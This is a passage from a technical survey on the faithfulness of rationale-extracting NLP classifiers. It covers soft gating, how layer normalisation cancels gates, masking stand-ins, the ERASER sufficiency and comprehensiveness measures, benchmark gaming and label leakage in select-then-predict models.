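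Berman and colleagues also leave the classifier frozen, but they multiply its embeddings directly by the gates. They tested the method on a model that sorts DNA sequences into four broad groups, including bacteria and viruses. They trained the gating network so that the gated sequence would still get the right label, while the same sequence with its gates inverted (0.9 becoming 0.1) would produce a prediction close to guessing.

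| Input to the frozen classifier | Accuracy on the four groups |
|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.05% |
| Sequence with soft gates | 98.39% |
| Soft gates rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.42% |
| Inverted soft gates | 46.70% |

The average gate was 0.73, and the low gates rarely reached zero. The drop of 22 percentage points after rounding suggests that the classifier was still using the tokens the gates had turned down. However, rounding gives the classifier a kind of input the gating network never trained with, which could cause some of the drop.

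The same experiment exposed a problem with mean pooling, where a transformer classifier bases its prediction on the average of all token outputs. Berman and colleagues expected a completely masked sequence to give a near-uniform prediction, but with mean pooling it didn't. A position whose embedding is zero still produces an output vector, which enters the average. They fixed this by applying the gates a second time, just before averaging. Classifiers that use only the output of a special classification token didn't need the fix.

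### What attention selects without a separate gate

Attention already resembles a soft gate, because it multiplies the vector for each token by a weight between 0 and 1. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, proved which tokens a very simple version comes to favour. Their model has one layer:

$$f(X) = \sum_t a_t\,(E_{x_t} \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(p \cdot E_{x_t})}{\sum_s \exp(p \cdot E_{x_s})}.$$

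Here $E_{x_t}$ is the token's embedding, and $v$ is a fixed vector that turns an embedding into evidence for or against the positive label. The vector $p$ is the embedding of the classification token and sets the attention weights $a_t$.

The result depends on a token's signed frequency, $\alpha_s$. This is the token's count in positive texts minus its count in negative texts, divided by the number of tokens in the dataset. After one training step of size $\eta$, the embedding of token $s$ moves by approximately $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\alpha_s v$.

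Suppose 100 beer reviews of 50 words each have labels for appearance. "Delicious" occurs 30 times in the positive reviews and 10 times in the negative ones, so $\alpha = 20/5000 = 0.004$. "Ruby" occurs five times, always in positive reviews, so $\alpha = 5/5000 = 0.001$. The first training step moves "delicious" four times as far as "ruby", although "ruby" is the better clue and the only one of the two that concerns appearance.

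The second part of the proof trains $p$ while holding the other embeddings fixed. It assumes that every text contains exactly one token that occurs with only one label, and that all the other tokens are equally common with both labels. If the direction of $p$ converges, attention must select all of these single-label tokens, but it may also select some irrelevant ones unless a further condition holds. The theorem's stated bound also requires more than $10^{44}$ numbers per embedding, even for two texts of two tokens each.

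The experiments are therefore better evidence about real models. Wu and colleagues trained all the parameters on movie and Yelp reviews and found the same pattern in one- and two-layer models, which gave more attention to tokens more strongly associated with a label. But this mechanism selects only for correlation. An actor's name that occurs only in positive reviews, like the ones Eshuijs and colleagues planted, meets the proof's definition of an important token just as well as "wonderful" would. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only how often tokens occur, not the causal structure between them.

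### How layer normalisation cancels a gate

Most transformers repeatedly rescale their vectors to keep training stable. In layer normalisation, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton introduced in *Layer Normalization* (2016), the network subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, includes the small constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero:

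$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

A learned scale and shift usually follow, but they are the same for every token and don't affect the argument. If a gate $g > 0$ multiplies $x$, the mean becomes $g\mu$ and the variance becomes $g^2\sigma^2$. Leaving out $\epsilon$,

$$\mathrm{LN}(gx) = \frac{gx - g\mu}{g\sigma} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} = \mathrm{LN}(x).$$

The vector (2, 0, −2) has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.63, so it normalises to (1.22, 0, −1.22). Multiplying it by a gate of 0.1 gives (0.2, 0, −0.2), which has a standard deviation of about 0.163. This also normalises to (1.22, 0, −1.22), so the next layer receives the same vector for the word as it would without the gate.

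The constant matters only for very small gates. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, a gate of 0.1 shrinks the normalised vector by about 0.02%, a gate of 0.001 shrinks it by 54%, and a gate of exactly zero makes it zero. Turning the gate down therefore has almost no effect until the gate is very close to zero.

This also affects training. Lowering the gate from 1 to 0.1 barely changes the prediction, so the cross-entropy does not counteract the penalty. The gate may therefore fall even for a word that the classifier relies on heavily, and anyone reading the gates would conclude that the word hardly mattered.

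*Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that a simpler form of normalisation also cancels any rescaling of its input. This form divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting the mean.

Blending with a baseline vector, as DiffMask does, avoids the cancellation. Suppose the baseline is (−1, 2, −1). A gate of 0.1 turns (2, 0, −2) into (−0.7, 1.8, −1.1), which normalises to (−0.55, 1.40, −0.86). The baseline alone normalises to (−0.71, 1.41, −0.71). Normalisation preserves direction once the mean is subtracted, and the blend points almost the same way as the baseline, so only a small trace of the word remains.

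A network without normalisation can also undo a gate if it trains together with the gates. If the gate scales the embedding of "delicious" down to a tenth, a later layer can learn weights ten times as large along that embedding's direction. A frozen classifier can't adapt like this, which is an advantage of the approach De Cao, Berman and their colleagues take.

### Where the gate has to sit

The cancellation is complete only if normalisation acts on the gated vector before anything else is added to it, which depends on the transformer's design. Each block has an attention step, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. A skip connection adds each step's input to its output. Older models such as BERT normalise after this addition, while many recent ones normalise before each step.

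| Where the gate acts | Effect of a gate of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| On the whole input embedding (word plus position), just before normalisation | Normalisation cancels it almost completely |
| On the word's vector only, before the model adds a vector for its position | The gate works, because the position vector keeps its full size and dominates the sum |
| On the input to a block that normalises before attention | Attention reads the word at full strength; only the skip connection carries the weakened vector |
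| On the input to a block that normalises after the skip connection | The gate still has an effect, because the block adds information from other tokens before normalising |
| On the final outputs, just before averaging | The gate works, unless the model normalises each output again before averaging |

The third case can mislead because the gated word's vector stays small on the skip connection, while other tokens still receive the word's information at full strength in the first block. After the block adds the attention output, the gate affects the mix of old and new information at the word's position, but the other tokens already have the word's information.

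*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) analyses a design called Peri-LN, which also normalises the input to the feed-forward step. That normalisation would cancel a gate placed directly before it, too.

### When the other words already know

Even a gate of exactly zero may not remove a word if an attention layer has already mixed that word into others. Suppose "orange" starts as the vector (1, 0) and "delicious" as (0, 1). An attention layer then replaces the vector for "orange" with 70% of itself plus 30% of "delicious", which gives (0.7, 0.3). If the model now drops "delicious" and keeps "orange", the 0.3 still shows that "delicious" was there. A reader who sees only "orange" highlighted would not know this.

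In *You Only Forward Once*, Jiang, Duan and colleagues (2023) built a model called YOFO. Its first BERT layers read the whole text, its middle layers drop tokens until a chosen share remains, always keeping the classification token, and its last layers process what is left. They first tried multiplying the dropped tokens' vectors by zero, but training went very badly, so during training they instead block other tokens from attending to the dropped ones.

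YOFO predicts from the full text, so it gives up the guarantee of a select-then-predict model. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that a rationale only needs to support a prediction and doesn't have to produce it. YOFO does well by that standard. On beer appearance, its rationales had an F1 of 89.2% against human highlights, compared with 82.8% for a select-then-predict model that also used BERT.

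Their tests of when to drop tokens show that the prediction may depend little on the words that remain. The table compares two schedules for the appearance task.

| When YOFO dropped tokens | Accuracy on validation data | F1 against human highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Between layers 3 and 6 | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Between layers 9 and 12 | 90.1% | 42.2% |

The later schedule gave better predictions but much worse highlights. By then the classification token had gathered information from the full review for nine layers, so it mattered less which words remained. Jiang and colleagues also found that the vectors of different tokens become very similar in BERT's last two layers, which they think makes it hard for the model to identify important tokens. In one example, a version that dropped tokens at layer 4 kept only "10" and "a" from a review of a hazy orange beer.

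Training a new model on only the selected words shows how much information those words contain. A new BERT trained on YOFO's rationales alone reached 86.8%, compared with 90.1% for the full text and 75.9% for always guessing the more common label. The rationales were informative, but they left out some of the useful information in the full text.

Jiang and colleagues also claim that YOFO suffers less from shortcuts because it doesn't predict from the rationale alone. As evidence, they report higher accuracy and better overlap with highlights on beer reviews whose ratings are correlated. Neither measure can show that the classifier ignored "delicious" when it read the full review.

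DiffMask avoids this leak. It also uses the full text to choose the gates, but it then applies them to the input embeddings and reruns the classifier from the start. De Cao and colleagues also tried masking the vectors inside the network, with very different results. In the sentiment classifier, the classification token and the separator that marks the end of the text could both be dropped from the input without harm, but their vectors inside the network were the most important of all. The researchers suggest that the model uses the separator to collect information from the rest of the sentence. Selecting among internal vectors can therefore show where the network stores information, but not which words it came from.

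### What can take a removed word's place

A model that removes a word has to either replace it or close the gap. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five options: a zero vector, a special mask token, deletion, blocking attention to the word, and averaging the prediction over other words that could fill its place. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages the results of three of them (deletion, blocked attention and the mask token) so that its conclusions don't depend on a single choice.

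A word whose embedding is set to zero still receives attention. In the one-layer model of Wu and colleagues, a zero embedding gets a score of 0, which adds $\exp(0) = 1$ to the softmax denominator. Suppose a selector keeps 10 words out of 100, each with a score of 1, and sets the other 90 to zero. The kept words then receive $10e/(10e + 90)$, or 23%, of the attention. The other 77% goes to zero vectors, so the evidence from the kept words is less than a quarter as strong as it would be if the 90 words were deleted.

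Brinner and Zarrieß blend each word with the padding token, which fills short texts out to a standard length. They reason that a classifier learns to ignore padding because it occurs regardless of the label. That is plausible if the classifier could attend to padding during training, but many implementations block such attention, so the classifier cannot learn what the token means. While searching for the best mask, they also add random noise and set some mask values to exactly 0 or 1. Without the noise, F1 against human highlights fell from 0.473 to 0.454. The search takes two to three minutes per text with BERT.

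| Stand-in | Main side effects |
|---|---|
| Zero vector | Still takes up attention and may mean something to the network |
| Learned baseline | Needs training of its own, and its meaning depends on the classifier |
| Padding token | Neutral only if the classifier has learned to ignore it |
| Mask token | Marks where a word was; BERT may guess the word from its neighbours |
| Blocked attention | Passes nothing on from the word, but leaves a gap in the positions |
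| Deletion | Shortens the text and joins words that were apart |
| Random draw | May add new evidence or restore the original word; averaging over many draws is slow |

Deletion can change the meaning of what remains. If a selector drops "head but" from "little head but good colour", the predictor receives "little good colour", which sounds like criticism. A mask token keeps the words apart, but a classifier trained without it has not learned how to handle it. Replacing the removed words with randomly drawn ordinary words makes the text look more natural, but a language model filling the gap in "a very ___ ruby colour" could well put back "pleasant", the word the selector removed.

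## What makes a selection faithful, and how is that measured?

What replaces a removed word also affects how a rationale is evaluated. Nobody can look up which words a neural network relied on, so most tests of faithfulness remove some words and measure how much the prediction changes. That change depends partly on how the classifier responds to the altered text.

### A matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed definition of faithfulness in 2020, but they traced the existing tests to three assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. The second is that a model that makes similar predictions for two similar texts has reasoned similarly about them, so the two explanations should also be similar. The third is that some words matter more than others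 and that each contributes independently, which researchers use to justify deleting words and observing the effect. Words don't always contribute independently, however. In "not bad", for example, "not" reverses the meaning of "bad".

With assumptions this strict, a single counterexample is enough to call a method unfaithful, and researchers kept finding counterexamples. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this unproductive because an explanation is much simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information and will always be wrong for some input. They proposed measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a group of similar texts, but didn't give a formula. A method might be good enough for movie reviews but useless for question answering.

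They also wanted to keep human judgement out of the measurement, including indirect tests of whether explanations help people make decisions. Suppose a program highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this program, because a sensible-looking highlight signals a correct answer, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the classifier reached its decision.

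### Two subtractions

The most common measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human highlights. A 2025 survey, *Towards Transparent AI*, still describes the two measures as widely adopted. Let $x$ be the full text, $r$ the rationale, $x \setminus r$ the text without the rationale, and $\hat{y}$ the label that the classifier predicts from the full text:

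$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid r),$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus r).$$

Suppose a full-text classifier gives our beer review a 0.95 probability of being positive about appearance. The probability is 0.90 for the phrase about the ruby red-amber colour alone, and 0.40 for the review without that phrase. Sufficiency is $0.95 - 0.90 = 0.05$ and comprehensiveness is $0.95 - 0.40 = 0.55$.

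A good rationale has a low sufficiency score, meaning that it nearly reproduces the prediction on its own, and a high comprehensiveness score, meaning that removing it weakens the prediction. Both scores can be negative. Negative sufficiency means the classifier is more confident with the rationale alone than with the whole text, and negative comprehensiveness means it is more confident with the rationale removed. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, so comparing scores across papers is risky.

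Both formulas use the predicted label, so they also apply when the classifier is wrong. If a classifier relies on "delicious", deleting the colour phrase might lower the probability only to 0.93, giving a comprehensiveness of 0.02.

For methods that give every word a score, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. They also compute the scores for words in random order, since even a random half of a review may contain plenty of evidence. These are their results on movie reviews, all for the same BERT-based classifier:

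| Ranking method | Agreement with human highlights | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random order | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME explains a prediction using a simple model that imitates the classifier. Of the three methods other than random order, it agrees least with people but does best on both measures of faithfulness. The contrast is greater on reports of medical trials, where attention scored 0.506 for agreement with human highlights, against 0.014 for random order, but its comprehensiveness was −0.002, no better than random. The classifier used on these reports was poor, with an F1 of 0.43, so its predictions may not have depended much on any particular words.

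### Scores that disagree

For the same prediction, the rationale that scores best on sufficiency can differ from the one that scores best on comprehensiveness. For example, a classifier might give the review "Stunning colour, never dull" a 0.95 probability of being positive (the numbers in this example are invented).

| Rationale | Probability from the rationale alone | Probability without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
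|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stunning" | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| "never" | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

"Stunning" wins on sufficiency because it is enough to carry the prediction. "Never" wins on comprehensiveness because removing it leaves the word "dull" unopposed.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals can occur between any two of three measures. The third is infidelity, which measures whether importance scores correctly predict how the output changes when the input does. Another 2026 survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, similarly mentions that explanations that do best on the share of words one must remove to flip a decision can do worst on sufficiency.

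Shanklin and colleagues argue that "accurately represents the model's behaviour" leaves several choices open, including which altered inputs to compare and what response to count as favourable. They don't conclude that one measure is right, and they argue that people who choose a measure have to justify it by the explanation's purpose. Their test case is the notice in which a US lender must state its principal reasons for refusing credit. They examined a US bank's proposed procedure for picking those reasons and found that the legal setting supports some of the procedure's choices but doesn't settle others.

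Faithfulness scores can also be misleading when comparing different classifiers. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two models that add up fixed weights for four words. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the other, so the correct ranking of the words is known. Removing words from the most to the least important lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second model the average is 0.90. Both rankings are perfectly faithful, but the second model gets the better score because it relies on fewer words.

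Edin and colleagues found that, in real classifiers, the best achievable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another on the same data, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first model but poor for the second. Their correction rescales each score relative to the worst and best values possible for that model and text, and it changed which models ranked as most faithful. They list eleven published studies that compare unadjusted scores across models, including Chen and Ji's work and Chrysostomou and Aletras's study of out-of-distribution data.

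### Masked text is unfamiliar text

When a classifier trained on whole reviews is given "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" followed by a hundred mask tokens, its confidence might fall because evidence is missing or because the input is unlike its training data.

An experiment on photographs suggests how large the second effect can be. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant colour. The accuracy of a classifier trained on unaltered images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task had therefore survived, and the first classifier's accuracy fell largely because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

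Hase and colleagues removed the same random words from the same sentences but varied what replaced them. With BERT on SST, accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens. Because the removed words were identical, the difference must come from how the classifier handles the two replacements.

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as the remedy. They remove the words or pixels that a method ranks highest, train a new model on what remains, and measure how much accuracy falls. But the new model is not the one that needed explaining, and it may learn to use information that the old one ignored, in which case accuracy stays high even though the explanation was correct.

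A retrained model can also learn the answer from which parts of the input were removed. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task where a model must tell whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good explanation method marks the object, and the test blanks it out. The retrained model can then infer the answer from the position of the blank. Rong and colleagues make the blanks hard to detect by filling them in from neighbouring pixels with added noise, which also removes the need to retrain. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that both kinds of test still have a bias connected with blurriness.

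Hase and colleagues agree that unfamiliar inputs are a problem but disagree with the usual argument. For a particular trained classifier, they say, replacing the words clearly caused the drop. In their view, the problem is that people expect a score to reflect what the classifier learned from data. Their example is a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To test how much "wonderful" matters, one replaces it with a mask token and compares the two predictions. The mask token never appeared in training, so the second prediction depends largely on the model's random starting values and other settings. Two models that learned the same thing about "wonderful" could therefore get different scores.

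They added masked texts to the training data. Each text in a batch appeared twice, once whole and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets and nearly eliminated the differences between stand-ins.

Training on masked texts also changed the scores. On BoolQ, Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of words for each text and kept the set with the highest comprehensiveness. The average score was 55.8 percentage points for ordinary classifiers and 31.6 for those trained on masked texts. Their explanation is that texts with words removed are unfamiliar to ordinary classifiers, which makes it easy to find some set of words whose removal sends the confidence towards 0. Part of the 24-point gap could reflect a real difference in how the two kinds of classifier use words, but a gap that large is reason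 to distrust high scores from ordinary classifiers.

### High scores without better rationales

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited the fact that masked text looks different from ordinary text. They trained a detector to distinguish original texts, rationales alone, and texts without their rationales, and placed it in front of an existing classifier. The combined program passes original texts to the classifier as usual. It returns a probability of 1 for the predicted label when the input is a rationale alone, and 0 when the input is a text without its rationale.

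In the beer example, this would change sufficiency from 0.05 to −0.05 and comprehensiveness from 0.55 to 0.95, while the prediction and the rationale would stay the same. On movie reviews, where the rationale was the 10% of words that received the most attention, the trick raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 and left F1 at 92.4. On MultiRC, it raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.10 to 0.75, compared with 0.31 for LIME without the trick.

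Such a program would have to be built deliberately, but Hsia and colleagues are concerned with what happens when researchers compete on these scores. Trying to raise the score on a good benchmark should lead to real improvements, but here the score can approach its maximum without any. Hase and colleagues' results suggest that unfamiliar input may also raise the scores of methods that weren't designed to exploit it.

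Some methods optimise such measures directly. In *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021) rewarded a model when its selected sentences preserved its prediction and the remaining sentences did not. Adding this reward to training on human highlights improved agreement with those highlights by up to one F1 point on two of three datasets. Optimising the measures without human highlights didn't produce good agreement, but this isn't evidence against the measures as tests of faithfulness.

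### Training the classifier to read masked text

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended training on masked texts, for which Hase and colleagues had used a few fixed masking rates. They left half of each batch unmasked. For each text in the other half, they drew a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masked that share of tokens at random. The classifier learned to handle any amount of masking, and they tested the same classifier that people would use.

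Madsen and colleagues applied this to RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on 16 datasets with five training runs each. Accuracy on unmasked text did not fall. With every token masked, a classifier should do about as well as always guessing the most common label. Ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than that, but those trained on masked texts matched it. The researchers also used a statistical test for out-of-distribution inputs to compare the model's internal vectors for masked test texts with those for masked validation texts. Only the models trained on masked texts passed consistently. The researchers acknowledge that passing doesn't prove an input is familiar to the model, though failing suggests that it isn't.

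They then tested nine ways of scoring words. For each one, they masked the top-scoring words, rescored the rest, and repeated this until no words were left. The result is the average gap in performance between this procedure and random masking. The table shows some results for the two-label version of SST.

| Scoring method | Does it separate words for and against the label? | Gap below random masking (points) |
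|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | 12.2 |
| Integrated gradients | No | 13.7 |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 31.8 |
| Masking one word at a time | No | 16.6 |
| Masking one word at a time | Yes | 51.6 |
| Search for the most damaging order | Yes | 56.4 |
| Gradient times input | Yes | −3.7 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that methods based on masking are the most faithful. The table gives some reason for caution, because most of the advantage comes from separating words that support the label from words that oppose it. A method that makes this distinction can remove only the supporting words, and the opposing words that remain can push the classifier to the wrong label. Among methods that don't make this distinction, masking one word at a time leads by only about three points, and it has no lead on bAbI-2, an artificial reasoning task. The search method comes first on SST partly because it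 optimises the quantity that the test measures.

The training needs up to about twice as many passes through the data, and on two artificial tasks up to three of five runs with the larger RoBERTa failed to train properly. It also would not stop a deliberate trick like that of Hsia and colleagues, because a detector can still distinguish masked text from whole text even when the classifier has been trained on both. But it does deal with accidental effects of unfamiliar text, and it takes much less computation than retraining for every explanation method.

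### What select-then-predict models guarantee

Select-then-predict models seem to avoid these problems because the predictor receives only rationales, including during training. DeYoung and colleagues call such models faithful by construction and do not compute sufficiency or comprehensiveness for them. Recent papers make similar claims. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) states that predicting from the rationale alone ensures a faithful interpretation, and *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* concludes that the selected words were responsible for the classification.

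The guarantee itself is simple to state. If $s$ is the selector and $f$ the predictor, the model computes

$$f\big(s(X) \odot X\big).$$

If the mask stays fixed, changing any dropped word to another word leaves the predictor's input, and therefore its output, unchanged. This requires a mask of exact zeros and ones, applied to the words themselves before any layer has mixed them. The predictor must also share no internal vectors with the selector. DeYoung and colleagues mention the need for the two parts to be independent in a footnote.

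In practice the mask can change with the text, because the selector takes the whole text as input. Suppose someone changes "delicious" to "disgusting" in our beer review. The selector drops the word both times, so the predictor never receives it. But the change might lead the selector to keep the remark about low carbonation instead of the phrase about colour. The predicted appearance rating could then fall because of a word that appears in neither rationale.

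This also makes the ERASER measures hard to apply. If one deletes the colour phrase and reruns the whole model, the selector picks other words and the prediction may stay positive. Comprehensiveness would then be near zero, even though the phrase was the predictor's only input. Bypassing the selector and feeding the predictor the rest of the review gives it a kind of text it never trained on.

### The selector's hidden reasons

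In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue that explaining a rationale model requires explaining its selector. They imagine a classifier that reads the full text and assigns a label. A selector then keeps the first word if the label is positive and the first two if it is negative. A predictor that sees only these words can recover the label by counting them. It will be as accurate as the classifier, but the selected words won't explain how the label was chosen.

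Such label leakage is easy to notice when the rationale is "The" or "The beer". Zheng and colleagues therefore change the selector to keep the three most positive words after a positive decision and the three most negative words after a negative one. The rationale then looks excellent, although a hidden classifier still made the decision first. One could train a single neural network to imitate the classifier and selector together, and it would look like any other select-then-predict model.

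Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues (2026) follow a similar order in *Tree-of-Evidence*, a system that selects hours of measurements and passages of radiology reports to support predictions about intensive-care patients. They write that separating the selector from the predictor means the model "cannot 'cheat'" by using evidence it hasn't selected. But the search first computes a prediction from all the evidence, then looks for a small set that reproduces it. The predictor also always receives information from chest X-rays and heart recordings, which is never part of the selected evidence. With as few as five pieces of evidence, the system retains over 98% of the full model's performance, measured by how well it ranks patients by risk. This shows that the evidence is sufficient, but not why the full model reached its prediction.

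Zheng and colleagues also trained a HardKuma model and a REINFORCE model on the five-label version of SST, then tested how the rationales changed when they replaced single words with synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". People checked 100 replacements and judged that 91 kept the sentiment and that the same rationale would still work in all 91. When the model's prediction stayed the same, the rationale changed 33.5% of the time for HardKuma and 22.6% for REINFORCE. In the HardKuma model, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one, often five or more words away.

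This violates Jacovi and Goldberg's second assumption, that similar inputs with similar predictions should get similar explanations. The violation is smaller than it looks from the percentages, since most altered rationales differed by only one word. Zheng and colleagues also counted a word as selected whenever its HardKuma mask value was above zero, so a tiny shift in that value could count as a change in the rationale.

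In a user study, graduate students who knew machine learning saw ten of a model's selections and then tried to match rationales to sentences before and after a replacement. They got 45 of 80 right, compared with about 40 expected from guessing. The study was small, but its results don't suggest that people can learn from examples to predict which words the selector will choose.

The best reply to Zheng and colleagues is to claim only that a rationale identifies the words the predictor received. This is true even in their example, where the predictor used only the first word or two. Because they built their selector by hand, it shows that such a model is possible, not that training usually produces one. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, one counterexample isn't enough reason to reject every model of this kind.

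The reply is right as far as it goes, but the design doesn't guarantee that a highlighted phrase caused the whole model, selector and predictor together, to decide as it did. Many readers will take the highlight to mean that. An auditor can look at the rationale to see whether an applicant's name reached the predictor. To find out whether the name affected the decision, the auditor has to change it in the original text and rerun the whole model.

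## Can the choice of words give away the answer?

Suppose every beer review contains one comma and ends with a full stop. A selector reads each review in full, then keeps only the full stop if the review is positive about appearance and only the comma if it is negative. A predictor trained alongside this selector soon learns the code and is then always right, although neither mark describes the beer. Hsia and colleagues give nearly the same example. The exclusion guarantee still holds, since the predictor receives only punctuation. The answer reaches the predictor through label leakage, in which the choice of tokens carries information about the label beyond what the tokens themselves mean.

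### How much a selection can carry

Choosing one token among $n$ can carry up to $\log_2 n$ bits. Distinguishing two labels takes only one bit, so a choice between two tokens is enough to encode the label. In a review of 145 tokens, the limit is about 7.2 bits for a selector that keeps one token and about 63 bits for one that keeps 14. The selector can reach this limit only if the predictor can tell which positions it kept. If the model deletes the dropped words and closes the gaps, the predictor can't tell one comma from another, which lowers the limit. A stricter length penalty doesn't prevent the leak, because the selector can encode the label in its choice of a single token.

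Rong and colleagues separate what the kept values reveal from what the mask reveals. Let $Z$ be the masked input, $M$ the mask and $Y$ the label, and let $I$ stand for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Then

$$I(Z;Y) = \underbrace{I(Y;Z \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(Y;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(Y;M \mid Z)}_{\text{mitigator}}.$$

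They derived this for tests that blank out pixels and retrain a classifier, but the algebra holds for any masked input. In the punctuation example, with equally many positive and negative reviews, the left side is 1 bit. The mask information is also 1 bit, because a mask that keeps the last token always means "positive". The feature information is zero, because the punctuation adds nothing once the mask is known. The mitigator, which is the information the mask adds once the masked text is known, is also zero, because the surviving token reveals the selector's choice.

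The mitigator is zero when a reserved symbol marks every removed item. Rong and colleagues' hard-to-detect fillings raise it until it roughly cancels the mask information. They acknowledge that the filled-in image and the mask can't be fully independent if both depend on the label.

### Deciding first, selecting afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call such selections Trojan explanations because they carry information in a form readers would not expect. The selector might encode the label in the positions of the kept words, in their number, or in an arbitrary code such as commas and full stops. If it finds evidence for every class but one, the absence of evidence also identifies the remaining class.

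To look for such codes in real models, they trained a second network to guess a model's decision from its mask, without any words. The network scored 69.1 for Lei's model on IMDB movie reviews and 62.8 for HardKuma on SST, where random guessing would score 50. It scored lower with masks from FRESH, at 52.2 on SST and 54.2 on IMDB. With masks from Lei's model on reports of medical trials, it did practically no better than random guessing.

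However, position can be informative even when the selector isn't encoding the answer. If unhappy reviewers tend to put their complaint last, a selector that simply picks the relevant words will leave a pattern in the mask that the predictor may never use. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that their result doesn't prove that the predictor uses the signal. In another test, they counted punctuation marks, capital letters and tokens in the selected text. For Lei's model on IMDB, these counts predicted the decision with a score of 57.8, against 51.2 for the same counts over the full review, so selection strengthened the signal only modestly.

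They also describe a "dominant selector", which needs no secret code. Their example is a fictional review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector might decide that the review is negative because of the word "Iran", then select "disappointed", which the predictor would interpret in the ordinary way. The rationale would look sensible but hide the selector's prejudice. Zheng and colleagues' selector, which made a hidden negative decision and then kept the most negative words, works the same way.

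Jacovi and Goldberg propose making the prediction before selecting words. The predictor classifies the full text, a selector searches for words that support that classification, and the predictor is run on those words to check that they give the same result. The selector can no longer influence the prediction, and accuracy stays the same as the full-text classifier's. But because the predictor uses the full text, the method no longer guarantees that unselected words have no effect on the prediction.

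### Why joint training rewards the code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that leakage can be the best solution to the training objective. Their result covers tasks where the input fully determines the label and there are no more labels than input features. If training rewards correct predictions and penalises longer selections, the optimal selector keeps at most one feature per input. It classifies the input itself, then keeps the feature it has assigned to that class. Keeping no feature can also signal a class. When labels are noisy, different selections can stand for different probabilities, such as a 60% or 90% chance that the label is positive.

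They also proved that jointly trained selectors leave out what they call control flow features, which determine which other features matter. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If it is abnormal, a heart scan helps predict whether a patient with chest pain will die, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can include the right image and leave out the troponin value, because the choice of image already reveals whether troponin is abnormal.

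To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, a separate evaluator trained to predict labels from randomly masked inputs. Each feature has a 50% chance of being kept, whatever the input contains. The evaluator isn't trained on the selector's choices, so it can't have learned their code. In the punctuation example, the full stop would appear equally often in the positive and negative reviews used to train the evaluator, so its predictions would be right half the time.

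REAL-X, their remedy, trains its predictor in the same way. The selector then learns to choose features that help this predictor, which never adapts to the selector. If the selector keeps only a full stop, the predictor gives the correct label a probability of 50%, a loss of 0.69. If keeping only "ruby" raises that probability to 80%, the loss falls to 0.22, so the selector does better by keeping "ruby".

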